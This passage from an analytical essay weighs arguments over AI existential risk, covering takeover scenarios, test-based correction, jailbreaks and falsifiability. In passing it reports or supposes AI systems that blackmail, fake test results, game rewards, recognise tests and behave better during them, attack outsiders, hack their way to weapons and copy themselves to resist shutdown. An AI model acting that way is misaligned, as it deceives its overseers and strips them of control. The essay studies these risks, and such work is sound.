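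A better objection is that the dragons are unfriendly from the start and nothing their keepers do can change them. The two sides disagree about whether developers will create unfriendly AI and whether they can correct it. The nod is a further assumption. According to Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), Yudkowsky expects it because he thinks advanced AI systems will reach agreements that avoid conflict with each other. Ideally, they would read each other's code and adopt a shared goal that gave each as much as it could expect to win by fighting. Bayesian Investor doubts it would go so smoothly, because an AI's values may not fit into an explicit formula and the AI might lie about which code it is running.

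A simple calculation shows why the two stories lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose people check an AI n times as it becomes more powerful, and fix whatever faults they find. If each check independently has a chance q of revealing a serious fault, the chance that the fault survives every check is (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Chance that each check reveals the fault | Fault survives 5 checks | Fault survives 20 checks |
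|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 95% | 82% |
| 10% | 59% | 12% |

Slower growth leaves time for more checks, which help only if each check has some chance, q, of revealing the danger. In the dragons story q is zero, because the dragons reveal nothing until they are strong enough to win. Barnett and colleagues assume that q is fairly high. Real checks aren't independent, because a fault that escapes one test will often escape the next test of the same kind. If an AI can recognise a test, q is lower still.

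Barnett and colleagues have evidence that correction can work. From GPT-1 to GPT-5, OpenAI's models became much better at following instructions because the company released them, noticed problems and patched them. But developers can notice a problem and still fail to fix it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of jailbreaks, which are pieces of text that make a model ignore its restrictions. In 2025 people were still finding them within hours of a new model's release, even though every developer had known about the problem for years.

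Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the case for slow growth without comparing AI to enhanced people or Microsoft. If somebody can build an impressive system, somebody could probably have built a slightly less impressive one a little earlier. People would then see AI transforming the world before the situation became desperate, and have time to prepare.

In *What if AI is developed only slowly, and it slowly integrates with society?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they predict "endpoints, not pathways". They argue that AI would keep improving, people couldn't keep up, and AI systems would gain more and more power until some group of them could take the planet's resources. *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* considers a gentle version in which people control AI reasonably well at first and the Earth is a protected zone, while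 AI systems run an economy that ordinary humans are too slow to take part in. This version doesn't require the dragons to hide their intentions, so it avoids the weakest assumption in the original story. But its details are science fiction, so it can't show that such a future is likely.

### Making jet aircraft safe

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has compared AI with long-haul jets. Nobody in 1925 could have worked out how to make them safe, because nobody had invented the jet engine. Engineers later made them extremely safe through decades of careful refinement, without any special recipe. Barnett and colleagues make the same point about cars, planes and electricity.

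The argument behind LeCun's comparison adds to the case for repeated correction the premise that people can't usefully work on a machine's safety before they have some idea of its design. This premise was stronger when AI systems mostly answered questions. AI agents have since broken into other people's computers, so researchers have plenty of real faults to study.

The history of jets supports the rest of the argument up to a point. In 1954 two Comets, the first model of jet airliner to carry paying passengers, broke up in flight. The authorities grounded the fleet. Engineers put a Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly pressurised its cabin until the metal split, and designers learned to build stronger cabins.

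The best reply is that those crashes left people alive to investigate them. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "ideas and theories can only be tested before the gap", meaning before AI is strong enough to kill everyone. If the first serious failure comes after that, nobody will be left to investigate it. A test of an aircraft's wings is also more trustworthy than a test of an AI that may recognise the test and behave better during it.

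This reply depends on dangerous faults staying hidden until the disaster. The incidents of July 2026 showed that some faults appear earlier, and the comparison with jets is good for those. The comparison also gives little support for leaving AI companies alone, because refinement made jets safe with the help of authorities who could ground them.

### Is the theory unfalsifiable?

Barnett and colleagues' most serious complaint is about method. In the chapter where Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they expect AI to have alien motives, they give about 800 words to a conversation between two aliens and over 1,400 to an invented company called Galvanic and its AI, Mink, but cite practically no experiments. Barnett and colleagues say the theory is closer to theology than to science unless it makes falsifiable predictions about systems that come before superintelligence. They don't demand evidence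 from a hostile superintelligence itself, which would be unreasonable.

Readers can still find the argument despite the parables. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* states three premises: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail. The review also finds two premises that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on but barely defend. One is that nobody will soon be able to build a superintelligence without also giving it the power to pursue long-term goals of its own. A reader of the Mink story could easily miss this premise, because Mink already has goals by the time they matter to the plot. A review in Lawfare likewise says the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before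 the first superhuman system.

Defenders answer that some dangers can't appear until AI is very capable, so their case has to rest on reasoning. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that when researchers produce dangerous behaviour in an experiment, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial, although it was only meant to show that such behaviour is plausible. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* agrees with Barnett and colleagues that the arguments are unfalsifiable and have little evidence behind them, but notes that this doesn't make them wrong.

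People sometimes settle a question about a disaster by theory alone. Cegłowski's talk opens with the physicists who asked in 1945 whether the first atomic bomb test could set the atmosphere on fire. They couldn't find out by trying it, so they did the calculations and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski points out that they could trust the answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has similar laws for the motives of trained AI systems. That lack is the strongest part of Barnett and colleagues' complaint, and it counts equally against anyone who claims to know that AI will be safe.

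The reply about endpoints has a similar limit. We can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without predicting the moves, but only because we have seen many such games.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest testing AIs in unusual and high-pressure situations, because an AI that truly wants to help and one with strange drives would both be helpful in normal conditions. They list blackmail, faked test results and a model that walled *Minecraft* players into a small box to protect them, and say the list looks just like what their theory predicts. If so, good behaviour in such situations has to count against the theory. Suppose someone gives the theory a 50% chance, and thinks bad behaviour is 90% likely if it is true and 60% likely if it is false. Seeing bad behaviour should then raise their estimate to 60%, while seeing good behaviour should lower it to 20%. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say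 how much good behaviour would change their minds, and they add that lessons from language models may not apply to superintelligence at all. Soares was equally vague in 2022 about which levels of ability would reassure him.

Their successful predictions are also less impressive than they look. Another forum reader points to a 1998 experiment, done before MIRI existed, in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles. So nobody needed a special theory of alien minds to predict that AI systems would exploit badly designed rewards.

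Barnett and colleagues are not much clearer about what would change their minds. They say the theory most naturally predicts that we would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, so catching some would presumably support it. But they treat blackmail and antisemitism as evidence of human-like motives, and strange responses to jailbreaks as irrelevant because a superintelligence wouldn't face inputs designed to trick it. With these two replies, they could dismiss almost any bad behaviour short of such a plot.

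A fairer test would have both sides write down beforehand how often they expect models to cause harm in a fixed set of unusual situations. The UK AI Security Institute's 100 scenarios would have suited this well. Mythos 5 often tried to attack outsiders in them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that making AI nice is easy. Mythos 5.1 hardly ever did, which looks like successful correction unless the newer model was only better at noticing tests. The two sides would have had to agree in advance on how to distinguish these two explanations.

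### The sceptical case without a story

Critics of AI risk arguments can make their case without comparisons. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) collected three common arguments against the risk from interviews and opinion pieces and rewrote each as premises and a conclusion. They reject all three arguments, and one of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development, so they are not neutral either. But readers can check each premise separately.

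Their first example is the argument that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Its proponents claim that such talk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, and turns companies' and politicians' attention to the future. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They also note that California's governor signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes while vetoing one about catastrophic risk. They accept that there may be some trade-offs, and their examples can't rule out a modest distraction.

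According to the second argument, AI threatens our existence only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, so we should work on those failings and needn't spend much on scenarios about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues object that the first premise can become true by definition. Suppose several research groups each act sensibly, but their results become dangerous when somebody combines them. A defender could call the lack of coordination a human failing too. But if every possible disaster is put down to a human failing, the premise gives no guidance about what to fix. Working out which failings matter most may also require studying the extreme scenarios.

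The third argument does the same job as the enhanced humans and Microsoft:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints, such as people deciding to build it, automating the whole economy, or giving it access to weapons.
2. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
3. Therefore people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

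Readers can more easily see how much the argument depends on the word "opportunity" when they have no engineered people to picture. People may have an opportunity without recognising it, or recognise it and do nothing.

Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after superintelligence are nearly useless, because a superintelligent AI could hack its way to weapons, make backups of itself and prepare for any attempt to switch it off. This argument depends heavily on Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. An AI that fits the definition might well do all this, but the first dangerous AI may not fit it. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI systems are powerful in some ways and not in others, and the later checkpoints could still work during that period.

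The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, wrote that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is "don't build one". To follow this advice, people would have to recognise such a machine before they finish it, but new abilities have often surprised developers. Competing companies would also all have to hold back. When the Future of Life Institute asked them to pause for six months in 2023, none did.
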